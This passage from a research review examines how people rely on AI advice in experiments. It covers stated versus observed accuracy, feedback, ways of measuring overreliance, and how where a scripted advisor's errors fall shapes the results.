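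Before the feedback screen, people followed the model more often if they had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had been told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. After the feedback screen, the stated accuracy still had an effect but explained only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

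In the second experiment (757 people), the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and it was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates, which made up the first half. If the model had been right on all 20, people still followed it more when its stated accuracy was 90%. If it had been right on only 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect. In the third experiment (1,042 people), the stated accuracy was 50% or 90% and the observed accuracy in the first half was 55%, 80% or 100%, but the second half was the same for everyone. People who had seen a more accurate first half followed the model's later advice more often, whatever accuracy they had been told. With this wider gap between the stated accuracies, the stated figure also still had an effect after feedback, even when the model had been right only 55% of the time.

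In this last experiment, people responded differently to identical advice on identical questions depending on the advisor's record, so reputation matters beyond the quality of each recommendation. The classifiers trained to different levels could not provide this comparison. Yin and colleagues did not report separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, so the experiments show that people relied on the advice more, but not whether they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

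The effect of a low stated accuracy is less clear. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine accepted more of the AI's predictions when they were told any accuracy figure than when they were told none, even if the figure was 50%, no better than chance. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency. In Yin and colleagues' study, people who were told 60% behaved much like people who were told nothing. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of deceptive reviews, an accuracy statement combined with guidelines did not significantly raise trust either. The boost from a 50% figure may therefore be specific to one set of participants or one wording.

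It does suggest that some people treat a percentage as a mark of quality without working out what it implies. Making the number easier to understand may not change that. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained the figure with familiar analogies and found that understanding it better did not necessarily improve people's reliance or their results.

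### Advisors that are always wrong

Without a stated accuracy, people have to judge an advisor by what they observe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most conditions the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

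The first four questions were ones the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The assistant agreed with the participant on two of the four in every condition. An always-right assistant agreed with the two correct answers, and an always-wrong assistant agreed with the two incorrect ones. So although the script depended on the participant's answers, as Mizrak and colleagues' did, neither the assistant's accuracy nor its rate of agreement varied with how much the participant knew.

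Here is how often participants took the model's side on the fifth question:

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | one they were unsure of | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | one they were unsure of | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations only (203 people) | the one they were most confidently right about | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
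| 3, conversations only | the same | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People learned a great deal from four trials when they got feedback after each question. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times (the difference between 38% and 48% is not significant). The third experiment is the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and the advice on the final question was always wrong.

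People without feedback still noticed some errors. When the assistant disagreed with them on the first four questions of the second experiment, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often. They apparently resisted some bad arguments but didn't let these lower their trust in the assistant later. Trust started high and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow.

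The third experiment also had a condition without conversation, in which a message only named the answer. People followed these hints less, but a good record still helped when they got feedback. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Researchers who use one-line advice can therefore expect its accuracy to matter if participants see the right answers, and perhaps hardly at all if they do not. A fourth experiment, with feedback, found that the record mattered less when the advisor was another person. Acceptance of a language model's advice rose from 55% when it had been right half the time to 90% when it had always been right, while for human advisors it rose only from 45% to 51%.

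Many studies, including the coffee-machine experiment, gave participants no feedback and did not state the AI's accuracy. Their results therefore describe how people respond to wrong advice from an AI whose quality they don't know, whatever its set accuracy.

### Moderate differences in accuracy

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracies of 65% and 90%, which are more typical of real advisors than 0% or 100%. In each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles, one of which an automated aid recommended as Plan A. They also judged whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate, and they got feedback after every mission.

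The researchers counted a trial as reliable only if the aid gave accurate information and recommended the right vehicle. On some unreliable trials the aid miscalculated but still picked the right vehicle, so its recommendations were right on more than 65% or 90% of trials. The researchers did not tell participants these figures. They told one group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. Because the stated and observed accuracies varied together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

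People trusted the 90% aid more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and decided faster with it (14.3 seconds against 17.2). When Plan A was right, they chose it and judged its information correctly 93% of the time, against 88% with the 65% aid. That difference came from people whose display showed the aid's final scores but not how it had reached them. People who saw both did no worse with the 65% aid. The results were the same or stronger on the 90 missions that were identical for both groups, so the mix of missions does not explain them.

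In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people played a game in which they drilled for oil on a map of 32 by 32 cells, with an AI suggesting where to drill. The best of the AI's three versions suggested promising cells. To make the other two less accurate, the researchers shifted each suggestion a random distance instead of scripting right and wrong answers. Each click revealed the oil underneath, so players got constant feedback. They stayed closer to the suggestions of the more accurate versions. Their answers in a survey afterwards varied less with accuracy than their clicks did, so people can apparently adjust to an AI's accuracy without being fully able to report it.

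### When does advice stop helping?

In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies of alarms and other diagnostic aids, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time leaves people worse off than no aid. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, give a threshold of around 75%, or d′ = 1.35. d′ measures how far apart, in standard deviations, an aid's readings are when there is a problem and when there is none. For an aid that misses problems as often as it raises false alarms, a d′ of 1.35 corresponds to 75% correct. Below the threshold, they write, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

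This dependence is what does the harm, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a person is right with probability *q* on her own and the advice is right with probability *p*. When they disagree, she switches to the advice a share *f* of the time, and she is no more likely to switch when it is right than when it is wrong. When they agree, switching changes nothing. Her final answers are then a blend of her own and the AI's, and her accuracy is

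(1 − *f*)*q* + *fp* = *q* + *f*(*p* − *q*).

The advice helps her if *p* is greater than *q* and hurts her if it is smaller. For someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, then, the break-even point is simply her own accuracy. A fixed threshold of 70% or 75% would be right only for tasks on which people alone do about that well. (Alarm studies often give people a second task as well, so an aid can also help or hurt by changing how much attention is left over.)

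Later experiments fit this better than they fit a fixed number. The contrarian AI in Mizrak and colleagues' study was right 36% of the time for people who were right 64% of the time. They switched answers on about 30% of trials, so the formula predicts a final accuracy of about 56%, close to the 58% that their switching rates imply. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right on half of the problems, well below either threshold, but people who had it still averaged about 51%, while people without it averaged 45.8%, which was lower than the assistant's own accuracy.

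People who can tell good advice from bad can also gain from an advisor that is less accurate than they are. Tejeda and colleagues' weakest classifier was less accurate than people but improved their answers. Solans and colleagues describe their AI as less accurate than people playing alone, but players tended to score higher with it. Participants in both studies got feedback throughout, which probably helped them learn when to take the advice.

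Yin and colleagues explored how individuals had changed after the feedback screen and found that people tended to trust the model more if it had beaten their own score and less if it had not. This rule follows from the algebra for someone who has no better way to judge the advice. The pattern did not hold when the model had done much worse than its stated accuracy.

### Why an overreliance rate needs the set accuracy beside it

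Consider someone who is right 70% of the time and gets advice that is right 90% of the time. Each question has two options, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In 100 questions, both are right on 63 and both wrong on 3. They disagree on 34, of which the AI gets 27 right and she gets 7 right. Here are four ways of handling the disagreements:

| What she does when they disagree | Right out of 100 | Overreliance | Underreliance |
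|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 70 | 30% | 30% |
| Follows half the time, at random | 80 | 65% | 15% |
| Always follows | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows only when the AI is right | 97 | 30% | 0% |

If she cannot tell good advice from bad, she cannot achieve the result in the last row, and her best strategy is to always follow the advice. She then accepts all the wrong advice, so her overreliance is 100%. An interface that made her follow the advice at random half the time would reduce her overreliance to 65%, but she would get ten fewer answers right.

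With the set accuracy at 50%, always following still gives 100% overreliance and 0% underreliance, but she gets 50 questions right, and she would get 70 by ignoring the AI. The same two rates described her best policy in the other experiment. A reader cannot tell whether always following is a good policy without knowing the set accuracy and how well people do without the advice.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by working out what she could have achieved. Their rational baseline is the score from the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it, which here is 90. Their rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If nothing in the material separates good advice from bad, the benchmark is also 90, so the person who always follows has lost nothing and her 100% overreliance is not a fault.

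If the material does contain the clues, the benchmark rises to as much as 97, and she has lost seven answers. Under the framework, these are all reliance loss, because she followed the advice on every disagreement, while the ideal decision-maker would follow it on 27 of the 34, or 79%. Someone who also followed the advice on 79% of disagreements, but picked them at random, would have no reliance loss. That person would get only about 86 right, and all 11 missing answers would be discrimination loss. So persuading the first person to follow the advice less often, without helping her see which advice is wrong, would leave her with about four fewer correct answers.

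Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published data. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Hardly anybody could have beaten the AI by adding their own judgement, so the design is a poor test of whether a person and an AI do better together. The results were quite different for the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where the AI was about as good as people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* had suggested that explanations led to overreliance. People did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

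The main version of this analysis gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight. Most questions in such data have unique text, so the calculation assumes she should have known which answer would turn out better. This inflates the benchmark and probably the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar questions grouped together, which errs in the other direction, and report the same conclusions.

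The main finding of the coffee-machine experiment in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* was that people overrelied on the AI more when the headset showed the machines through the walls than when it showed a flat map. Without the AI, the median score was 0.66 with the see-through view and 0.88 with the map. The scripted AI scored 0.75 in both. Someone who could not judge its suggestions would therefore have gained by following them with the see-through view and lost by following them with the map. Participants who followed more suggestions with the see-through view may have been responding sensibly to a display that made the task harder. Their median score with the AI was 0.70, so they might have done better by following every suggestion.

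### Advisors that seldom err

Most of the scripted advisors described so far were right between 60% and 80% of the time, partly because researchers need cases of wrong advice to study. Many systems that people use at work are right far more often. Whether the results apply to those systems depends on how people respond to occasional mistakes by an advisor they have good reason to trust.

The evidence suggests that people catch fewer of an advisor's mistakes when the advisor is more accurate, though it is uneven. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants worked with classifiers that were right 3%, 76% or 97% of the time. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the classifier's answer and away from the truth. By this measure, people trusted every version of the 97% classifier more than every version of the 76% one. In Gegoff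 and colleagues' experiment, people with the fuller display rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from an aid that was 65% accurate, but only 65% of those from an aid that was 90% accurate. People with the plainer display showed no such difference, and neither did the two groups combined (p = 0.11).

Jones and colleagues' experiments come close to testing how people respond to an advisor's first mistake. After the assistant had given four right answers, with feedback, two thirds of participants let it talk them out of the correct answer they had been surest of. In the first experiment, which used a question they were unsure of, 96% accepted a false answer from an assistant with a perfect record, against 71% when it had been right half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 people. Four right answers are weak evidence that an advisor is nearly perfect, since one that is right 80% of the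 time will get four in a row 41% of the time. Some of Yin and colleagues' participants saw 20 right predictions in a row, but even a model that is right 90% of the time would produce such a run about one time in eight.

Longer experiments are expensive. A participant needs an average of 16 trials to see four mistakes at 75% accuracy, 40 at 90% and 400 at 99%. Gegoff and colleagues ran sessions of two and a half hours, and the 90% accurate aid still gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations. Researchers can instead recruit many people and show each of them a single mistake after a long run of good advice. With 400 participants, the standard error of the share who accept the mistake is at most 2.5 percentage points. This design measures overreliance well for the group, but one mistake per person is too few to estimate an individual's rate.

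In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, cognitive forcing would have lost more right answers than it gained once the AI's accuracy passed about 80%. When an advisor seldom errs, rejecting even a little more of its right advice can outweigh the gain. Suppose an interface cuts the share of wrong advice that people accept from 60% to 40%. At 99% accuracy this gains at most one right answer in 500, so the interface does net harm if it also makes people reject one piece of right advice in 100 that they would have accepted. It could still be worth using if accepting wrong advice does far more damage than rejecting right advice, as it might in medicine. A study at 75% accuracy cannot show whether the interface is worth using, because that depends on how often the real advisor fails, on which questions it fails (mostly hard ones, if it is a trained model), and on how much harm each kind of mistake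 does.

The studies that set accuracy at 60% to 80% probably apply best to people's first encounters with an AI. Participants who get no feedback and hear no accuracy figure rely on their own expectations, which the set accuracy hardly changes, so they might treat a wrong answer much the same way if the AI's other answers were nearly all correct. The experiments with feedback suggest that someone who has checked a system's work for months and almost always found it right would accept more of its mistakes than participants in a 75% study do. None of those experiments lasted long enough to show how many more.

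## Error placement: which questions the advice gets wrong

Two simulated advisors can both be right 80% of the time but make errors on entirely different questions. One might be wrong on questions that most people get wrong, and the other on questions that almost anyone could answer. Researchers who write the advice have to choose which questions it gets wrong or place the errors at random. Their choice changes the reliance scores even if participants treat both advisors the same way, and it may also change how participants treat them.

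Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, distinguish three patterns. An advisor with human-like errors is wrong on the questions that people most often get wrong. An advisor with anti-human-like errors is wrong on the questions that people most often get right. Random errors fall on questions picked by chance. "Easy" and "hard" here refer to how well people do without help, so researchers have to measure that for each question before they place the errors. (How absurd the wrong answer looks is a separate matter, since an advisor can miss an easy question narrowly or wildly.)

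### Same accuracy, different overlap

Suppose a person working alone gets 25 of 100 two-option questions wrong, and the advice is wrong on 20. Anywhere from none to all 20 of the advisor's mistakes could fall on questions she also gets wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the expected overlap is five questions (25% × 20% of 100).

| Number of questions | Errors overlap fully | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
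|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| Only the person right (trials for RSR) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the advice right (trials for RAIR) | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Disagreements | 5 | 35 | 45 |
| Best possible joint score | 80 | 95 | 100 |

The best possible joint score is what she would get by choosing the right answer whenever she or the advisor has it. Every row depends on *b*, the number of questions both get wrong. There are 20 − *b* trials for RSR, 25 − *b* for RAIR and 45 − 2*b* disagreements, and the best joint score is 100 − *b*.

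In this example, she always keeps her answer when the advice agrees with it. When the advice disagrees, she switches 40% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| Result | Errors overlap fully | Errors are independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Overreliance | 20 of 20 = 100% | 11 of 20 = 55% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Underreliance | 3 of 80 = 4% | 12 of 80 = 15% | 15 of 80 = 19% |
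| RAIR | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| RSR | no trials | 60% | 60% |

Her habit, her score and the advisor's accuracy are the same in all three columns, yet her overreliance ranges from 40% to 100%. The plain definition includes mistakes she made before she saw the advice, and there are more of these when her errors overlap more with the advisor's. Two studies could therefore report overreliance of 40% and 55% from people who behave identically, only because one placed the wrong advice on easier questions.

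RAIR and RSR avoid this problem but need enough trials. With full overlap, her RAIR is calculated from five trials and has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points with no overlap. Many experiments have closer to 20 questions than 100. With 20 questions, full overlap would leave one trial for her RAIR and none for her RSR.

Overlap also limits how much a better interface could help. If the AI errs only on questions the participant would also get wrong, her judgement cannot raise the joint score above the AI's own 80, which she could reach by accepting every recommendation. If she switched to the AI's answer on 60% of disagreements when the advice was right and 30% when it was wrong, she would score 78 with full overlap, 82.5 with independent errors and 84 with no overlap. An interface that teaches people to tell right advice from wrong would look nearly useless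 with full overlap and fairly good with none.

The example is simplified. On questions with more than two options, the person and the advisor can disagree and both be wrong, so switching doesn't help. The advisor's errors also can't fully overlap with those of everyone in a group, because people miss different questions. Most importantly, people switch at different rates on easy and hard questions. People who know the answer will usually reject wrong advice, so placing errors on easy questions should raise RSR even if people's opinion of the advisor stays the same.

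### Eighteen advisors with errors placed by difficulty

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran the most direct test of error placement. Participants did the speed-dating task from Yin and colleagues' experiments, predicted whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21. Each task had 50 cases. The researchers first had 305 people, about 100 per task, judge all 50 cases without advice. They used the share who got a case right to estimate its difficulty to within about 10 percentage points. Every task included cases that nearly everyone got right and cases that most people got wrong.

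The researchers then made the advice by taking the true answers and flipping some of them. For a human-like aid, they flipped the answers to the cases with the lowest human accuracy. For an anti-human-like aid, they flipped those with the highest, and for a random aid they chose the cases at random. They made each type of aid at two levels of accuracy. The lower level matched the majority vote of the first group, which was right on 76% of the ages, 64% of the speed dates and 60% of the defendants. The higher level was 84% on every task. This produced 18 aids across the three tasks.

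Another 596 people (901 in total) each worked with one aid. For each of 50 cases, they answered, saw the aid's advice and answered again. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right. For the last 25, they got no feedback, but they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. After each half, they estimated how accurate the aid had been.

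People thought the human-like aids were about 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones, though the true accuracies were equal. Most of this gap came from lower ratings for the anti-human-like aids, which made mistakes on easy cases. People rated them 4.7 points below the random aids, while the human-like aids' 1.4-point lead over the random aids was not significant. The 84% aids were about 17 points more accurate on average than the majority-vote aids, and people rated them 14.5 points higher. At that rate, moving an aid's mistakes from hard cases to easy ones lowered its perceived accuracy about as much as losing seven points of true accuracy. People also found the human-like aids more useful, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and more predictable, by 0.6.

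Here is how they used the advice. The last two rows are estimates from the researchers' regression:

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Anti-human-like errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from the advice | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Switched to the advice when it differed | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Rise in agreement with the advice, all cases | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| Switched when the advice was right (RAIR) | 47% | 37% | 36% |
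| Switched when the advice was wrong (1 − RSR) | 34% | 21% | 12% |

People were 17 percentage points more likely to take opposing advice from a human-like aid than from an anti-human-like one. But the anti-human-like aids disagreed with them more than twice as often, so people changed their answers more often overall with those aids, by about five percentage points. A researcher who reported only how often people took opposing advice would conclude that they rely more on human-like aids, while one who reported only how often they changed their answers overall would conclude the opposite.

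It is harder to tell how much of the 17-point gap reflects people's opinion of the aids, because the disagreements arose on different cases. An anti-human-like aid's wrong advice contradicted people on cases that most of them found easy, so they had good reason to keep their answers, whereas a human-like aid's wrong advice contradicted the minority who had got a hard case right, perhaps by luck. The regression allowed for some cases being more persuasive than others, but that doesn't capture the difference between right and wrong advice on the same case. The same design allows a cleaner comparison. At 84% accuracy, the human-like aid errs on the eight hardest of the 50 cases and the anti-human-like aid on the eight easiest, so both give the same right advice on the other 34. Any difference in how often people follow the advice on those 34 cases would have to come from what they think of the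 aid.

The same caution applies to the last two rows. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimate that the gap between taking right advice and taking wrong advice was nearly twice as wide with anti-human-like errors as with human-like ones, yet they conclude that error placement did not help people tell good advice from bad. They may still be right, because people who reject a mistake on an easy case may be relying on what they know about the case rather than on anything they have learned about the aid.

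Final accuracy was slightly higher with the anti-human-like aids, and the difference was borderline significant. People came closer to the best possible joint score with the human-like aids, but that score was lower than with the anti-human-like aids, as expected from the arithmetic.

### Why an easy mistake might cost more trust

A reasonable explanation for the lower ratings of anti-human-like aids is that failing an easy question is stronger evidence of a weak advisor than failing a hard one. Suppose a user thinks an advisor is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong advisor gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak advisor gets 80% and 40%. At first, she expects the advisor to get 55% of hard questions right. If it then fails a hard question, the chance that it is strong drops from 50% to 33% (0.30 divided by 0.30 + 0.60), and she should expect it to get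 50% of hard questions right. If it instead fails an easy one, the chance drops to 9% (0.02 divided by 0.02 + 0.20), and she should expect 43%.

This inference works for people, because someone who can't do simple sums is rarely good at calculus. It works for a machine only if the same tasks are hard for machines and people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this assumption "human projection" and test whether people make it. In one experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard maths question, saw whether it had solved a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

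Estimates fell after a failure, by about 5 percentage points more if ChatGPT had failed an easy question (one that 9% of people got wrong, on average) than if it had failed a hard one (77%). Difficulty had a larger effect after successes, when estimates rose about 13 points more if the question was hard than if it was easy. (Both differences are calculated from the regression slopes.) The researchers picked genuine ChatGPT 3.5 outputs from August 2023 to fit each condition, so the advice was curated but involved no deception.

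ChatGPT answered 82% of the 414 questions correctly, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. But participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest questions and 65% of the hardest. They therefore overestimated it on the easiest questions, where it was weakest compared with people, and underestimated it on the hardest, where it could have helped most.

### Mistakes people notice and mistakes they don't

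A mistake on an easy question can also lower an advisor's reputation simply because people notice it. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023), 225 people judged whether sentences from shopping requests had been correctly labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop. Some sentences made the product obvious, such as one about pockets and a hood. Others, such as one about wanting a new cheap one, gave no clue. The researchers had sorted the sentences by difficulty using labels from 54 other people. All of them had labelled the easy sentences correctly, compared with 70–80% for the difficult ones and only 40–60% for the "impossible" ones.

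Three invented classifiers each labelled the same 30 sentences and got eight wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. One made all its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible ones. Participants got no feedback, and the researchers did not tell them that a machine had made the classifications. Afterwards, they estimated the accuracy of the labels at 66% when the mistakes were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on impossible ones.

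Participants' answers to individual sentences help explain these estimates. When eight of the ten labels on easy sentences were wrong, people accepted only 21% of the ten, so they caught almost every mistake. When the classifier erred on difficult sentences instead, they accepted 58% of the labels on those sentences. Even if they accepted both correct labels, they must have accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. On impossible sentences, they accepted at least 59% of the wrong labels. Some participants said they agreed with the label when in doubt.

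The estimates therefore roughly followed the number of mistakes people had noticed. Those who saw easy mistakes accepted 64% of all labels and put the accuracy at 66%, which doesn't suggest that they penalized the advisor more for obvious mistakes than for others. The other two groups accepted 79% and 86% of the labels but estimated a lower accuracy than these rates, apparently because they remembered having doubts. The same seems true of people who saw the same 30 sentences labelled perfectly, who accepted 89% of the labels but put the accuracy at 82%.

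Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants, by contrast, learned about every mistake in the first half of the experiment, whether or not they would have spotted it themselves. They still rated the anti-human-like aids lower, so whether people notice mistakes can't be the whole explanation. But the gap was half the 12 points between Papenmeier and colleagues' easy and impossible conditions, as we would expect if feedback removed the part caused by overlooked mistakes. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ so much.

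When participants get no feedback, the researcher's choice of which questions the advice gets wrong affects the accuracy they can observe. If the advice is 73% accurate over 30 questions, participants see eight clear errors when the errors fall on easy questions, and perhaps three or four when they fall on questions that nobody can answer.

### From one mistake to the next question

Researchers had already studied how people respond when an automated aid makes mistakes on easy tasks. In an experiment published in 2006, people searched for targets with an aid that missed either easy targets or difficult ones. Those whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where it was most dependable because it missed no targets. They also performed worse overall. The effects were similar in a second experiment, in which the easy mistakes were false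 alarms.

This result fits a broader finding in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. People who believe an advisor is simply good or bad will think less of it on every question after it gets an easy one wrong, without learning where it fails.

More recent experiments, from 2022, tested the effect of one obvious mistake. Participants received ten recommendations about loans, simulated X-rays or containers of chemicals. For half of the participants, all ten were right. For the others, the seventh was plainly wrong, for example a full loan for an applicant with heavy debts and no job. That mistake made people rate the advisor as less reliable and depart further from its recommendations. It affected responses to human advisors at least as much as responses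 to machines. The experiments compared an obvious mistake only with no mistake, so they don't show that errors on easy questions are more harmful. A subtle mistake might have had as large an effect if people had found out about it.

These experiments also show a problem with studying obvious errors. The researchers couldn't tell inattention from excessive trust, so they excluded the 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, about one in six of those who received it. The results therefore describe people who noticed the mistake and leave out those who relied on the advisor most.

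People can learn a pattern of failure if it is clear enough. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths question to a person or an AI, and got feedback on the one they picked. Colours marked two sets of questions. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. At the end, 55% of participants chose this policy when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 73% chose it when the researchers presented the AI as a "black box". About a third of the first group gave the AI both sets, compared with 15% of the second. The colours probably helped a great deal. Scripted studies seldom mark their questions as easy or hard, and few have as many as 60 trials.

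### An experiment with no clear effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran an experiment with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool make ten attempts. They guessed whether each one would succeed, then saw the result, and got a summary at the end. The tool failed on one, three or five of the attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Simple diagrams had as few as three boxes in a row, while complex ones had up to seven boxes and a fork.

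They then saw sketches of further diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it, wrote the instructions, and earned 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. A person who doesn't mind risk and thinks she has a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

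The number of failures affected bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The placement of failures had no significant effect, with average bids of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones (the difference before rounding was about one cent, p = 0.16). The researchers had predicted clearly lower bids after failures on simple diagrams, citing Papenmeier and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux.

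Two other results from the same data suggest a penalty. People's general expectations of how much AI would help them, measured before and after, differed significantly in the predicted direction (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures bid less if the failures were on simple diagrams. This subgroup result appeared only in the five-failure condition, and Anthis and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

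### Do the studies really conflict?

| Study | How people learned of errors | Payment for the response measured | Result for easy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues | only by spotting them | none | perceived accuracy 7 to 12 points lower |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | the researchers told them | up to 30 cents for an accurate estimate | estimated chance of success about 5 points lower |
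| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | feedback in the first half | none for estimates, 10 cents per answer in the second half | perceived accuracy about 6 points lower |
| Anthis and colleagues | they saw each result and a summary | bids towards a 50-cent reward | bids about 1 cent lower, not significant |

Feedback does not explain the conflict, since the penalty appeared with and without it, and participants in Anthis and colleagues' study saw every failure. Payment alone doesn't explain it either, because Dreyfuss and Raux paid people for accuracy and still found an effect.

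Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are converted to one scale. If an easy failure lowers someone's estimated chance of success by 5 percentage points more than a hard one, as in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, it should lower their bid for a 50-cent reward by 2.5 cents more. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of about one cent with a standard error of about one cent, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one cent in the opposite direction to three cents in the predicted direction, a range that includes both zero and 2.5 cents. They had planned for a sample large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, or 10 percentage points, which is larger than they would have expected from either study with feedback.

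The bids may also have been an insensitive measure. When the observed success rate fell from 90% to 50%, average bids fell by only six cents, equivalent to 12 percentage points of probability. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so each bid reflected confidence in their own skill as well as in the tool. Averaging the bids could hide learning, too. A participant who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less on those and more on complex ones, which might leave her average unchanged.

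The task probably matters as well. The hard diagrams in this experiment were more complex and took longer to draw, but most people could draw them correctly, whereas most people failed the hard questions in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. People may therefore have seen the tool as nearly as incompetent in the condition where it couldn't connect seven boxes with a fork as in the one where it couldn't connect three in a row.

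Another possible explanation, from Anthis and colleagues, is that people care more about whether they can predict a tool's failures than whether those failures resemble their own. Every participant saw the ten attempts in order of difficulty, from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so the failures came in a block and both patterns were easy to learn. The researchers propose a follow-up in which some failures depend on obscure features, such as unusual characters in the labels. This would separate the effect of a strange pattern from that of an unclear one, which earlier studies didn't do. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, for example, the anti-human-like aids were both stranger and, according to participants, less predictable.

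The experiments make it likely that mistakes on easy questions lower people's opinion of an advisor by several percentage points, partly because such mistakes are noticeable. The evidence that people then take less of its advice is weaker. It comes mainly from the target-detection experiments and from the comparison between 43% and 26%, which doesn't separate the effect of people's opinion of the aid from the effect of the case's difficulty. Bids for a drawing tool measure a different kind of reliance, because participants had no answer of their own to defend.

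### How the errors of current models compare

A script is realistic if its errors fall where real systems fail. The ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested in August 2023 failed about a fifth of the maths questions at every level of human difficulty, so a script with random errors would have imitated it well. That model is long out of date, and newer ones fail much less often on hard questions. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol needed at most four attempts to solve more than 90% of the problems in every physics benchmark tested, once experts had removed or corrected faulty items. The average success rate per attempt is a better guide for someone who asks for advice only once.

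In the audit behind that result, experts found flaws in all six benchmarks they checked, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. When a reference solution was wrong, the model had often solved the problem correctly. Such flaws distort measures of overlap because they make a model seem to fail on hard questions more often than it does. If a researcher used these scores to decide where a realistic advisor errs, the advisor would make too many errors on hard questions. Participants who got feedback based on the same answer key would also see correct advice marked wrong.

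Anthis and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier", in which AI systems do well on some tasks that people find hard and fail on some that people find easy. Their examples of failures on easy tasks are counting the letters in common words and answering reworded riddles. These examples come from research published in 2023 and 2024, so they show that language models have made such mistakes, but not how often current models make them.

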